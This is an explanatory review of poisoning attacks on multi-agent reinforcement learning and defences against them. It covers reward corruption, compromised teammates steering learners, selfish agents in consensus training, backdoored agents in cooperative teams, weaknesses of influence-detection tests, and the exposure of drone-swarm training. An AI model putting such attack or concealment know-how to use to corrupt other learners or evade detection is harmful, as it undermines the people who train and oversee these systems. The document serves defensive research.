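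Corrupting one agent's rewards may be enough to change how the others behave. In *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied strongly monotone games, which have a single equilibrium that well-designed learners provably reach. Their attacker knows one agent's payoff function and alters only the payoffs that agent observes. The agent changes its behaviour, the others respond, and all of them settle at a different point. The attacker can't choose that point freely, but the total change it must make to the payoffs grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

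Slower learning protects against corrupted rewards but delays convergence. For the fastest known algorithm in this setting, an attacker can shift the equilibrium with a budget proportional to T^0.83 over T rounds, while the algorithm withstands budgets below T^0.75. At a much slower learning rate, these exponents rise to about 0.97 and 0.95. Ignoring constants, the budget sufficient for an attack over a million rounds rises from about 100,000 to 630,000. Without an attack, however, the squared distance from equilibrium would shrink only to about a quarter in that time, compared with a thousandth at the faster rate.

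Yao and colleagues also simulated markets of 10, 50 and 100 competing firms that each choose how much to produce, with one firm corrupted. The shift got smaller as the number of firms grew, but this is weak evidence that large groups resist corruption. Under the stated settings, the corrupted firm's false payoffs make producing nothing its best choice at all three sizes. Its equilibrium output without the attack was 16.4, 3.5 and 1.8 units respectively, so it had less output to cut in the larger markets.

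### Problems that resist corruption

Liu and Lai's impossibility result shows that some games are hard to attack, but gives no general test for them. For a single learner, *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for *linear* decision problems, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a list of features for each state and action.

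The features link the learner's reward estimates for different actions. Suppose three actions have the feature values 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner fits a straight line to their rewards. The middle action's estimate is always the average of the other two, so it can't be higher than both. An attacker who corrupts the rewards therefore can't make the learner strictly prefer the middle action, even though the learner isn't designed to resist attack.

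The general test solves a convex optimisation problem to find the largest margin by which the target policy could beat every alternative, with rewards along the target's own path unchanged and the altered rewards still linear and bounded. If the margin is positive, an attack can succeed with total changes to the rewards that grow more slowly than T. Otherwise, no such attack works against every no-regret learner, and a standard algorithm already forces the attacker to keep changing rewards at a steady rate.

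Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tried the test on three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a car on a hill and a pendulum. The tasks are not linear, so the researchers trained networks to find approximately linear features. They collected 100 representations predicted to be vulnerable and 100 predicted to be robust. Judged by the learner's final behaviour, attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases in the first group and failed in 88% to 93% of cases in the second.

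The same task could receive either prediction, depending on the features a training run produced. Robustness is therefore a property of the representation and the attacker's target, and the theorem guarantees nothing about the original task. It also does not cover several learners, where the attacker must account for each agent's incentives and there may be more than one equilibrium.

### Learning from data that may be corrupt

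Designers can assume that some of a learner's data is false, rather than rely on attacks being difficult. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can inspect the dataset and replace a fraction ε of it with anything, including false states and actions. This attacker has broader access than Wu and colleagues' attacker but can change only a limited number of records. The defence replaces ordinary regression with methods that tolerate outliers, and uses pessimistic value estimates for actions that the data covers poorly.

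When a fraction ε of the data is corrupted in a linear game with H turns and d features, no algorithm can guarantee an error below order Hdε. Nika and colleagues' methods come close to this limit if the corrupted data still covers all the features well. If only the clean data is known to have adequate coverage, their general guarantee weakens to order H²d^(3/2)√ε. With 1% of the data corrupted, √ε is ten times as large as ε.

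A single-agent learner needs data on the policy it should learn, but a two-player game requires data on an equilibrium and on what happens when either player departs from it. In the two-by-two game above, checking that (1, 1) is an equilibrium requires data on (1, 2) and (2, 1) as well, though not on (2, 2). An attacker who corrupts the few records of a rare departure could therefore do disproportionate damage. Unless the learner knows roughly how much corruption to expect or the data covers every feature well, no algorithm can guarantee convergence to a Nash equilibrium.

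In *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026), Nika, Mandal and colleagues extended this approach to any number of agents, with their own interests. The data no longer contains rewards. Each record holds two histories of play and states which one each agent prefers, and the learner infers the rewards from these comparisons. The error is the Nash gap added up over all n agents:

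| Coverage of the clean data | What the method finds | Error from corruption | Practical to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | Nash equilibrium | about nε | no |
| One equilibrium and single-agent departures | Nash equilibrium | about n√ε | no |
| One equilibrium and single-agent departures | coarse correlated equilibrium | about n√ε | yes, in quasipolynomial time |

These rates leave out the number of turns, the number of features and the quality of the coverage. The dependence on ε matches the single-agent results. The factor n arises because the gap is a sum over agents, so the average error per agent doesn't rise with n in these rates. But the bounds get worse as features are added, and the number of features can rise steeply with n. If every joint action needs its own feature, ten agents with two actions each need 1,024 features per state.

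### Are several learners easier to corrupt than one?

There are reasons to expect corrupted rewards to harm a team more than a single agent. When a team shares a reward, one false value can mislead every member, and each member's response then changes what the others experience. Yao and colleagues proved that corruption can spread this way even when agents have separate rewards. But the mathematics doesn't establish whether the same corruption does more damage to a team. The rates in ε are similar for teams and single agents, and Yao and colleagues point out that single-agent learning has the same trade-off between speed and robustness.

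An experiment could answer this for particular tasks, but no published one appears to compare single-agent and multi-agent training under equal reward corruption. Keddouri and colleagues did not include a single-agent comparison with changing rewards, so their results can't show whether having several learners made the Simple Spread collapse worse.

In *Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, Choi, Cho and Lee (2025) claim that more cooperating agents make an attack easier, because a shared value function spreads each false reward over more updates. They describe a taxi-dispatch system but give no measurements. Another project page for the same report describes walking robots instead. It outlines a comparison of one robot with a team under two learning algorithms, but the results table is empty.

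That design wouldn't hold the corruption equal across team sizes. An object in the arena gives every robot a false reward of 100 whenever any of them touches it, while the true reward for walking is at most 1 per step. One touch therefore adds 1,000 in false reward for a team of ten, compared with 100 for a single robot, and a larger team has more chances to touch the object.

A fair test would also have to define "equal" corruption as either the same fraction of rewards altered or the same number of changes. Suppose ten robots each learn from 1,000 rewards. Altering 1% of the rewards takes 100 changes if each robot has its own record, but only 10 if all ten share one. The clearest comparison would use one task that either a central learner or several independent learners could control, such as Albrecht and colleagues' 11-by-11 grid. Both would train on the same shared reward with the same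 values altered, over enough seeds to measure how often each fails. Each would then be compared with its own performance on clean rewards.

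## A compromised team member during training

To corrupt an agent's rewards, an attacker has to intercept them between the environment and the agent, or alter the agent's stored data. Training several agents together gives an attacker another way to interfere, because each learner's partners are part of its environment. In the corridor, whoever controls robot 2 can change what robot 1 learns by driving robot 2 differently, even though robot 1's rewards and observations remain accurate.

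In a single turn, if robot 2 enters with probability q, robot 1 earns an average of 8 − 16q by entering and always earns −1 by waiting. Waiting is better when q exceeds 9/16, or about 56%, so an attacker who wants robot 1 to give way needs robot 2 to enter more often than that. But the attacker can't make robot 1 learn every behaviour. If robot 1 had a third action that always earned −2, robot 2 could never make that action the best choice, because waiting would still earn −1.

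### Steering a learner through its partner

Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this kind of influence is possible and what it costs. In their model, a learning agent (the victim) shares a fully observed environment with a peer that has a default policy π₁⁰. The attacker replaces π₁⁰ with another policy π₁, and the victim then learns a policy whose return is within ε of the best possible against π₁. The attacker wants the victim to adopt a target policy π₂† and wants to change the peer as little as possible:

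minimise Cost(π₁, π₁⁰) subject to ρ(π₁, π₂†) ≥ ρ(π₁, π₂) + ε for every alternative π₂

Here ρ is the victim's expected discounted return, and the cost measures how far the peer's action probabilities move from their defaults across all states. An attack that moves them less should also be harder to notice, since the peer still behaves much as usual. The attacker needs control of the peer but no access to the victim's rewards, data or learning algorithm. For small games, though, the method requires the attacker to know all the rules, including how the environment rewards the victim.

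A one-turn game illustrates the limits of this attack. The peer chooses a or b. The victim earns 1 for matching the peer's choice, 0 for failing to match it, and r for doing nothing, where r is between 0 and 1. By default the peer always chooses a, so the victim learns to choose a. Suppose the attacker wants doing nothing to be the victim's best action by a margin of at least ε. If the peer chooses a with probability p, the victim can earn an average of p by choosing a or 1 − p by choosing b, and one of these is always at least 0.5. The attack therefore works only if r is at least 0.5 + ε and the peer randomises. With r = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the smallest sufficient change is for the peer to choose a 60% of the time. With r = 0.55 and the same ε, the attack fails whatever the peer does. An attacker who could edit rewards without limit would avoid this problem by raising r above 1.

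In larger games, even deciding whether any attack exists is NP-hard. The problem is hard because the peer's policy affects the victim's return through both the reward in each state and how often the victim visits that state. If the peer's actions don't affect transitions and the victim keeps visiting every state, the best attack is easy to compute. Mohammadi and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the attack's cost, which grows with how much the victim could gain by departing from the target policy in a single state when the peer follows its default policy.

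The experiments used a nine-state navigation task and a warehouse task in which the peer sets demand and the victim buys stock. A search that changed the peer's policy in small steps found attacks that deviated much less from the peer's default policy than those found by simple baselines. The attack was harder when the attacker controlled the peer only part of the time or when the victim was further from a best response. In some settings the search found no solution.

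In two further tasks with neural-network policies, the target was for the victim to stop short of its goal. Five adversarial peers were trained for each setting, and then five new victims were trained against each peer. When the training objective gave enough weight to reaching the target, these victims ended closer to it than victims trained with random or hand-written peers.

The altered peer's policy stays fixed while the victim trains, so ordinary algorithms converge normally to the policy the attacker chose. These results therefore do not involve training instability. Mohammadi and colleagues did not test a defence and left larger groups of agents to future work.

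### Agents that average with their neighbours

A compromised agent can also mislead others through what it sends them. In *consensus* learning, a team trains without a central program. Each agent sees the full state and everyone's actions but only its own reward, and the team wants to maximise the average of all the rewards. Each agent therefore keeps an estimate of the team's average reward and another of its future value, and repeats three steps:

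1. It adjusts both estimates using its own reward.
2. It sends the parameters of both estimates to its neighbours.
3. It replaces its own parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'.

If every agent follows the procedure, they all converge to the same estimates, which reflect the team's average reward. In *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) studied what happens if one agent skips the third step, so that it still sends its estimates to the others but ignores theirs.

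Suppose five agents weight each other equally, four of them start with an estimate of 0, and the fifth always reports 10. After one round of averaging, the four are at 2, and after two rounds they are at 3.6. Their distance from 10 shrinks by a fifth each round, so after 20 rounds it is about 1% of its original size. Updates from the four agents' own rewards move their estimates back a little each round, but the learning rate shrinks to zero during training while the averaging continues at full strength.

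Figura and colleagues proved that, with linear estimates, the whole team converges to estimates based on the selfish agent's rewards alone. The other agents then use those estimates to improve their policies, and so work towards the selfish agent's goal. To cause this, the selfish agent needs only to take part in training as an ordinary member of the team. In a simulation with neural networks, five agents on a 6-by-6 grid each tried to reach their own position without colliding. All five succeeded when they followed the procedure, but when one agent was selfish, only that agent reached its position.

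### Discarding extreme values

The usual defence is to ignore the most extreme values. An agent that expects at most H faulty agents discards the H largest values above its own and the H smallest below it, or all the values on a side that has fewer than H, and averages the rest. A false value can remain only if it lies within the range of the honest ones, because otherwise it would be among the H most extreme on its side.

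The network also needs enough links to stay connected after every agent has discarded up to 2H values. The standard condition is *(2H + 1)-robustness*, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group must contain an agent with at least 2H + 1 neighbours outside that group. Even if every agent is linked to every other, this requires at least 4H + 1 agents, so a team needs five members to tolerate one faulty agent and nine to tolerate two.

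Trimming can cause errors even when every agent is honest. If five honest agents have estimates of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and H = 1, the four agents at 1 discard the 6 and stay at 1, although the true average is 2. The procedure can't distinguish an honest agent with unusual rewards from a compromised one.

Trimming each parameter separately can also distort the result, because parameters that are each within the permitted range can still be badly wrong in combination. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a small example. Three honest agents receive rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in one of two states, and a faulty agent keeps sending the same false parameters. The honest agents' estimate of the average reward in that state rises above 3, more than any of them receives.

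Their remedy reduces each neighbour's message to a single number, an estimate of the prediction error behind that neighbour's latest update. An agent can estimate this error because all the agents describe states with the same features. It then trims and averages the errors instead of the parameters. In the small example, this removed the overestimate.

Figura and colleagues proved that the honest agents' policies then converge to a neighbourhood of a locally optimal policy. The neighbourhood is larger when the honest agents' rewards differ more. If those rewards are identical, the neighbourhood for the estimates shrinks to a point. The proof also requires the faulty agents' policies to settle eventually. If they don't, the honest agents' environment keeps changing, even with perfect filtering.

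They tested a neural-network version on the 6-by-6 grid with five agents, averaging results over five random seeds. The faulty agent was selfish, sent constant values, or tried to lower the others' returns. Without trimming, the other agents performed poorly in all three cases. With trimming (H = 1), they learned near-optimal policies. Trimming made almost no difference when every agent was honest. The tests involved at most one faulty agent and did not compare the new method with ordinary trimming.

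*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) reports that existing decentralised methods guarantee only that agents get near the result they would reach without an attack, and that the size of the remaining error is hard to determine. The paper also notes that finding the exact optimum is generally impossible when some agents are faulty, and that checking whether a network is robust enough is coNP-complete, so nobody has an efficient method for large networks.

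Their own method reaches the same result as training without an attack, but it assumes a weaker attacker, who can corrupt at most F transmissions per step. Agents relay their neighbours' messages as well as sending their own. If at least r routes of one or two links connect two agents, each accepts the other's value only when r − F identical copies arrive. With F = 1 and r = 3, an agent needs two matching copies, and the attacker can forge only one.

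In simulations with ten agents learning to form a circle, the method did as well as training without an attack, while ordinary trimming and a version of the single-number method ended with visibly lower rewards. But Lee and Panagou assume that every agent is honest and only the links are unreliable. If a compromised agent sent the same false value to everyone, as the selfish agent did in the first grid experiment, the copies would all match.

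Filtering messages can't undo the damage a compromised agent does through its actions in the environment. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) makes this point about teams in which some members secretly replace their assigned actions.

### Backdoors

A backdoor leaves ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, so normal performance tests may miss it. *BLAST* (Fang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors in cooperative teams where only one agent has been altered. The paper assumes that the attacker is either a member of the group running the system or a contractor that trains models for others. The attacker can retrain one agent and modify some of its training data, but can't change the structure of its network. The altered agent cooperates normally until a chosen condition occurs, then acts in ways that lead its teammates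 to fail as well. The paper reports high success rates against teams trained with VDN, QMIX and MAPPO in StarCraft battles and a pursuit game, with little loss of ordinary performance. It also reports that the backdoor resisted three existing defences, but this evidence comes from the people who designed the attack, and three defences are too few to show that detection is impossible.

### Why diagnosis is hard

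A failed training run is weak evidence of an attack, because multi-agent training often fails without one. Suppose 1% of runs contain a compromised agent and always fail, and 20% of clean runs also fail. Then only about 5% of failed runs involve an attack, since 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.2) ≈ 0.05.

An analyst could instead look for signs that one agent is influencing another. *Transfer entropy* measures how much knowing agent A's last action improves a forecast of agent B's next action that already uses B's own last action. To test whether the improvement is due to chance, the analyst shuffles A's actions many times, recalculates the measure each time, and checks whether the real value exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones.

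Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tried this test on agents that could not have influenced each other. They trained Q-learners in separate runs of two games, a social dilemma and a coordination race, and then paired learners from different runs. Each run lasted 12,000 rounds. The rate of random exploration started at 100% and reached its minimum of 2% at round 7,823. With 2,000 pairs per game and 200 shuffles per pair, a sound test would flag about 5% of the pairs. The table gives the percentage it flagged:

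| Procedure | Social dilemma | Coordination race |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run, ordinary shuffling | 100.00% | 99.95% |
| First 8,000 rounds excluded | 3.05% | 11.80% |
| Whole run, shuffling within blocks of time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

The false alarms arise because all the learners change in similar ways as they train. Suppose two unconnected agents, A and B, each cooperate 50% of the time in the first half of training and 1% of the time in the second. If B has just defected, an analyst who doesn't know the stage of training should expect B to cooperate next with probability 17%. If the analyst also sees that A has just cooperated, the forecast for B rises to 48%, but only because A's cooperation means the run is probably still in its first half.

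Ordinary shuffling scatters A's early actions across the whole run, which removes this shared trend from the shuffled copies and makes the real data differ from them. Shifting A's whole sequence forwards or backwards in time, another standard method, still gave false-positive rates of 100% and 98.2%. Shuffling only within blocks of training time preserves the trend because each action stays near its original time. This worked with 16 to 256 blocks.

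Ignoring weak links wouldn't have solved the problem. In a smaller sample from the social dilemma, the false links were often as strong as real ones, and a cutoff strict enough to remove them all would also have removed 21.7% of the real links.

The correction also has limits. When Papadopoulos and Psannis put four learners in each run of the social dilemma instead of one, shuffling within blocks flagged 9.8% of unrelated pairs and excluding early training flagged 8.2%. Shuffling within blocks can also hide a real influence that changes slowly, because the shuffled copies retain slow changes. In one test, agents whose behaviour drifted on a fixed schedule influenced ordinary learners in the same run. Shuffling within blocks detected 43% of these links, while excluding early training detected 58%.

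An attacker who gradually altered a partner's behaviour might therefore escape the corrected test. Excluding early training would miss an attacker who interfered only at the start, when chance events can decide which of several outcomes a team reaches. Papadopoulos and Psannis did not test attackers, so both possibilities are inferences from their results.

Better statistical methods won't reveal an attacker who has not yet done any harm. In Sun and Wang's model, a central program announces a joint plan, and a fixed but unknown set of compromised agents may replace their own parts of it. The program has access to the plan, the rewards and the states, but not to the actions the agents actually took.

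For example, suppose plan A depends on agent 1 and plan B depends on agent 2. Each plan earns 1 if nobody interferes, but a compromised agent could reduce the plan that depends on it to 0. One of the two agents is compromised but has followed every plan so far. The record is the same whichever agent it is, so the program can't use it to work out which plan is safe.

Sun and Wang proved that this problem can persist however long training lasts. The observed rewards can be as high as the best secure policy would guarantee while the total shortfall against a worst-case attack grows in proportion to the number of episodes. Their learning algorithm does limit this shortfall. Over K episodes, the expected total is at most of order H²S√(AK), for H steps per episode, S states and A joint actions, plus a term for how far the attacks fell short of the worst possible. The first part becomes negligible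 per episode as K grows. The second part is zero if the attacker always does its worst, so it is easier to prepare for a partner that attacks at full strength throughout training than for one that holds back.

### From instability to concealed interference

The argument that unstable training could hide an attack combines several separate results. Mohammadi and colleagues measured how a partner can steer a learner, and Figura and colleagues showed, by proof and in simulation, how one agent can redirect a team that averages its estimates. Papadopoulos and Psannis measured how often ordinary changes during training cause false positives in a standard test for influence. None of them placed a compromised partner in an unstable run and checked whether an analyst could distinguish the attack from an ordinary failure. It is reasonable to expect that an attacker could use instability as cover, but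 this is an inference.

The contribution of partial observability is even less certain. The learners see the full state in Mohammadi and colleagues' model, in both consensus studies by Figura and colleagues, and in the work of Lee and Panagou and of Sun and Wang. Fang and colleagues' StarCraft agents see only part of the battle, but the attack starts from a team that has already finished training, so the study doesn't show what happens when the teammates are still learning. Hidden information should make a partner's interference harder to recognise, as the tiger problem suggests, but no experiment described here measures how much harder.

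Instability might even hinder the attacker. Mohammadi and colleagues found that a victim further from a best response was harder to steer, because the attacker had to make the target policy better than the alternatives by a wider margin. An erratic learner could therefore be hard to push towards a particular policy, even if it is easy to disrupt. But their victims were only imprecise and faced a peer with a fixed policy, so the result may not carry over to agents that keep adapting to one another.

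## Drone swarms: how exposed is their training?

An attacker can corrupt a drone swarm's training only if the swarm learned its behaviour, and it isn't public whether several prominent military systems did. Swarms that did learn seem like natural targets for the attacks described so far, because each drone sees only part of the situation, the drones depend on one another, and an enemy has obvious reasons to interfere.

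### How swarms are controlled

Drones can fly as a group without learning anything. In 1987 Craig Reynolds showed that simulated birds flock convincingly if each follows three hand-written rules: avoid hitting neighbours, match their speed and direction, and stay close to them. Another option is *model predictive control*, a form of optimisation in which a computer uses a model of the drone's physics to find the best manoeuvre for the next moment or two, carries out the first part, then measures again and recalculates. A learned policy replaces the rules or the calculation with a neural network. Training it may involve one learner or several, and the instability caused by learners that adapt to each other arises only when there are several.

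The American company Shield AI sells software called Hivemind for coordinating swarms. *Shield AI, ST Engineering join forces on fine-tuning drone swarms* (Gosselin-Malo, 2026) reports that Hivemind finds new routes as targets and conditions change, and that Shield AI designed it to keep working when GPS or radio links fail. A drone model equipped with it has completed about 200 flights in Ukraine. The article does not disclose how Shield AI trained Hivemind, or whether the coordination involves learning at all, since an optimiser could also replan routes.

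Swarmer, whose software has flown more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, says that data from those missions informs its machine-learning models and helps reproduce the performance of skilled pilots. That sounds like imitation of human flying, which needs only one learner and a fixed set of examples, but Swarmer doesn't name an algorithm in its description of itself.

Military trials may not settle the matter either. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* describes a trial called AWE26, whose biggest achievement was a system that let British, American and Australian swarms share data instantly. Swarms can do this regardless of what controls each of them.

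Research papers are more open about their methods. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained racing drones in simulation with several agents, then flew them without further training, in some races against a human pilot. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also moved its policies straight from simulation to reality, although it used a real drone only for the pursuer and simulated the evader. By contrast, *Task-Oriented Formation Decision via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on herding an attacking swarm, stores one state, one action and one reward per step, as an ordinary single-agent learner would.

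In both the racing and the interception flights, a motion capture system used cameras around the arena to track every drone's position precisely, and a computer on the ground ran the policies. Each racing policy used only its own observations, but those included accurate data on its opponents. The flights are good evidence that policies trained this way can transfer to real drones, but much weaker evidence about partial observability, because the cameras removed most of it.

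### A team that learns to make its pursuers crash

In *Learning Cooperative Strategies for Drone Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Llanes, Williams and colleagues from Georgia Tech and Sandia National Laboratories describe a learned controller from start to finish. They simulated a team of evaders trying to reach a goal that an equal number of pursuers defend. The pursuers can accelerate harder, so a lone evader usually gets caught. But pursuers that come within 20 cm of each other count as crashed and drop out, so the evaders do best if they lure the pursuers into each other and then head for the goal.

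Only the evaders learn, while the pursuers follow one of two hand-written rules. Under *pure pursuit*, a pursuer accelerates towards its target according to the distance between them and the difference in their velocities. Under *augmented proportional navigation*, it steers according to how fast the direction to its target is changing, with a correction for the target's sideways acceleration. Both rules use only the pursuer's own state and its target's position and motion, so a pursuer can't avoid other pursuers.

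The evaders observe far more. Each receives nine numbers for itself (position, velocity and orientation), the same nine for every drone, a flag for whether each drone is still active, and a code for which evader each pursuer is chasing. That adds up to 53 numbers with two drones a side and 105 with four. This is close to the full state, so the evaders are playing something like a Markov game with a shared reward, without the hidden information that makes the tiger problem hard.

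The shared reward adds 30 for each evader that reaches the goal at low speed and 10 for each pursuer that crashes into another, or 20 in the four-a-side game. It subtracts a few points when evaders collide or leave the arena. Getting caught carries no penalty in the two-a-side game, but Llanes and colleagues subtract 30 for it in the four-a-side game because they noticed that this made training faster. They then divide the total by the number of evader-pursuer pairs.

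The evaders all share one policy, which trains with MAPPO, the version of PPO with a central critic. Each batch of experience comes from 128 simulations of 256 steps (12.8 seconds of flight) each, and the learner makes five passes through it. Training for four-a-side games also includes two-a-side games so that the policy can practise with smaller teams.

The clipping limit was 5%, much tighter than the usual 20%. This should make the partners' behaviour change more slowly, but Llanes and colleagues didn't compare the two limits.

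The table shows the percentage of evaders that reached the goal. In the last two rows, evaders with less relevant training faced a full team of pursuers.

| Evaders' training | 2 v 2, pure pursuit | 2 v 2, augmented | 4 v 4, pure pursuit | 4 v 4, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full teams | 96.5% | 94% | 86% | 54% |
| One evader, one pursuer | 23% | 9.5% | 2.8% | 7.5% |
| No pursuers | 14% | 11% | 6% | 8% |

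Training in full teams made a large difference, which is strong evidence that the evaders learned to cooperate. They also beat an existing hand-designed guidance method, which got 79% of evaders to the goal in the two-a-side game with augmented pursuers and took about four times as long.

It is less clear why success fell from 94% to 54% with larger teams. Coordinating four learners may be harder, but the game also changed. The pursuers started in a box twice as wide, which makes them harder to bunch together, and the evaders started about two metres further away. Llanes and colleagues give one success rate per set-up and no spread across training runs, so we can't tell from their results whether training was stable.

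Llanes and colleagues then flew the two-a-side game with four palm-sized Crazyflie drones. Radio delays and limited bandwidth made the original policy hard to transfer, so the team changed the drones' control limits and retrained. The evaders again lured the pursuers together and reached the goal, but the rules were easier for them than in simulation. The pursuers now counted as crashed if they came within 50 cm of each other, and they started only 79 cm apart. Evaders could arrive at up to 0.6 metres per second instead of 0.1. They could also tilt slightly further than the pursuers, although the pursuers kept a large advantage in thrust. The team says that performance was comparable to simulation, but shows only one flight path and gives no success rate.

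In flight, the evaders seemed to exploit the pursuers' correction for sideways acceleration by moving up and down. A swarm that follows hand-written rules has no training data to poison, but an opponent can still learn its weaknesses, as these evaders did.

### From simulator to shared updates

Errors in a simulator carry over into any policy trained in it. Mednikov and Gal (2026), in *Calibrate Once, Fly Any Team*, trained one policy for every drone in a team, using a fast simulator that treats each drone as a moving point. They corrected this simulator with a group of small models that predict where it differs from a more detailed one. They trained these models on data from short flights by a single drone in the detailed simulator. They tested 24 combinations of task and team size, covering four tasks and teams of 3 to 18 drones. Training with the correction gave better results than training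 without it in all 24, and better results than training from scratch in the detailed simulator in 22.

If honest errors in a simulator can make every team worse, deliberate ones presumably could too. Those best placed to introduce them write the simulator, maintain the public code it relies on, or supply the calibration data. The main safeguard is *data provenance*, a record of where each input came from and who has changed it. Mednikov and Gal's approach makes this fairly easy because the calibration set is small and doesn't grow with the team, so a developer can repeat the flights as a check. But one corrupted set would affect teams of every size. Provenance also applies to code. Rudzītis and Chiumento, in *Trust-Based Information Filtering for Robust Decentralized Execution of Pre-Trained MARL Policies*, cite the exact version of the public MAPPO code they used, so others can check that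 they have the same one.

Anyone who can reach the training machine can alter the reward or the finished network. Llanes and colleagues' reward depends on just five weights. *Isolated training*, on a computer with no outside connection, keeps most people out and needn't be expensive. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports about 350,000 simulated steps per second on one machine with a single consumer graphics card. At that speed, a billion steps take about 48 minutes. Isolation doesn't stop a dishonest employee or contractor, the kind of attacker Fang and colleagues assume in their work on backdoors, so a second person also has to check the settings and results.

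Data from real flights is harder to protect. Hale (2026) reports in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* that the company Enabled Intelligence will use 500,000 hours of footage from the war in Ukraine to train AI for drones. One person watching for 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to get through it, so human checks can only cover small samples.

An opponent's attacks on deployed drones can also corrupt later training. If a false GPS signal misleads a drone, the false positions stay in its flight log. The attack then poisons the training data if a developer trains on that log as if it were accurate, whether or not the attacker intended it. This is an inference from how logs are made, not a documented incident. Recording which sensor produced each position, and whether another sensor disagreed, would help developers find the bad entries.

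#### Testing the policy and overriding it

*Acceptance tests* can show whether a trained policy behaves properly before it goes into use, whatever the cause of any fault. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) reports on drones that fly without a *safety filter*, a separate program that overrides dangerous commands. In 18 flights, no propeller came within 3 cm of an obstacle's rim. But when two drones met in the central opening of a tightly spaced row of obstacles, the policy kept steering them closer until they touched. The paper attributes the contact to the policy, not to errors in following its commands.

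Tests therefore need to cover awkward layouts as well as typical ones, along with different team sizes and sensing limits. The same policy, trained with three drones, also flew with five, which started outside one another's sensing range and detected each other only once they began to cross. Even 18 clean flights are too few to rule out a serious fault, since a policy that hit an obstacle in 15% of flights would still complete 18 in a row without a collision about 5% of the time.

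Developers can also vary the drones. *Merging model-based control with multi-agent reinforcement learning for multi-agent cooperative teaming strategies* (2026) combines learned policies with model predictive control. The policies were trained with a drone mass of 40.6 g, and the tests covered masses from 30.6 g to 50.6 g in 2 g steps. The paper also notes that a simplified drone model, apparently from Llanes and colleagues' study, transferred to real hardware but could be improved for more agile manoeuvres.

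Even thorough tests can miss a backdoor, but a *fallback controller* can limit the damage. It might be a safety filter or a simple rule that makes the drones hover, land or keep apart when something looks wrong. It can act without identifying whether a dangerous command came from a backdoor, a bad training run or a situation new to the policy. But it can prevent only the failures it detects. A collision filter would not stop a drone from flying safely to the wrong place, and if it relies on the same false position data as the policy, it will be wrong too.

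#### Learning after deployment

A swarm that keeps learning after deployment gives an attacker more opportunities. Thomas (2026), in *Synthetic and federated training*, reports that learning from the battlefield in real time is increasingly being considered for drone operations. One way to do this is *federated learning*, in which each vehicle or site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changes to the model to a central program, which combines them.

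Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* describes a partnership between Scaleout, a Swedish federated learning company, and AI Verse, a French maker of synthetic images. Their system trains computer vision, for example to recognise enemy drones, but does not train drones to fly together. Scaleout is also investigating federated learning in networks of drones and sensors in a separate project, but that doesn't show that any deployed swarm learns to fly this way.

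Anyone who controls one participating vehicle can send a false update. If the central program averages updates from 20 vehicles, an update 100 times the normal size would shift the average by five times the size of a normal update. Capping updates at the normal size would limit one vehicle's contribution to a twentieth of a normal update. The central program could also discard extreme values, as in the consensus defences. Federated learning also makes it harder to check where the training data came from. The footage never leaves the vehicle, which protects it from interception, but the central program receives only the update.

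A developer can collect the updates, test the combined model on an isolated machine and send it out only if it passes. This gives up some speed, which is the main attraction of learning in the field.

### What researchers have actually attacked

In *Explainable AI Based Diagnosis of Poisoning Attacks in Evolutionary Swarms*, Asadi, Rădulescu and Nowé (2025) poisoned data about a simulated drone task and tried to detect the damage. Their framework, PADEX, concerns drones that form groups to observe points of interest. Adding a drone to a group can reduce the group's net benefit, so the drones repeatedly adjust their choices in favor of those that bring more benefit until the groups are stable.

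They worked in four steps:

1. They solved this game from 10,000 random starting positions.
2. They trained a *random forest*, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict the best groups directly from the drones' coordinates.
3. They added false coordinates and poor groupings to its training data, with 10% to 40% of the data poisoned.
4. They used SHAP, a method that gives each input a share of the credit for a prediction, to compare the poisoned models with the clean one.

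The model's accuracy fell from 91% to 63% when 40% of the data was poisoned, and it predicted more costly groups. SHAP showed a statistically significant difference at 30% and 40% poisoning (p = 0.0005 and 0.0007), but not at 20% (p = 0.26). Asadi and colleagues say in their abstract that poor strategies can be identified once poisoning exceeds 10%, but their test doesn't support such a low threshold. The attack may still do harm at 20%, but this method didn't reliably detect it.

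The method also needs a clean model for comparison. Anyone who has one could run both models on the same cases and see where their predictions differ, or measure accuracy on trusted data. At 40% poisoning, a 28-point drop in accuracy would be obvious from 100 cases. SHAP might help explain which coordinates caused the errors, but the study doesn't show that it detects poisoning better than these simpler checks.

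More importantly, the poisoned random forest only predicted how the drones would group themselves, and it learned from labelled examples rather than by trial and error alongside other learners. PADEX is therefore evidence that false coordinates can spoil a model used to plan a swarm's work. It doesn't show that false data can corrupt multi-agent reinforcement learning, nor does it measure whether learning in a group makes poisoning easier.

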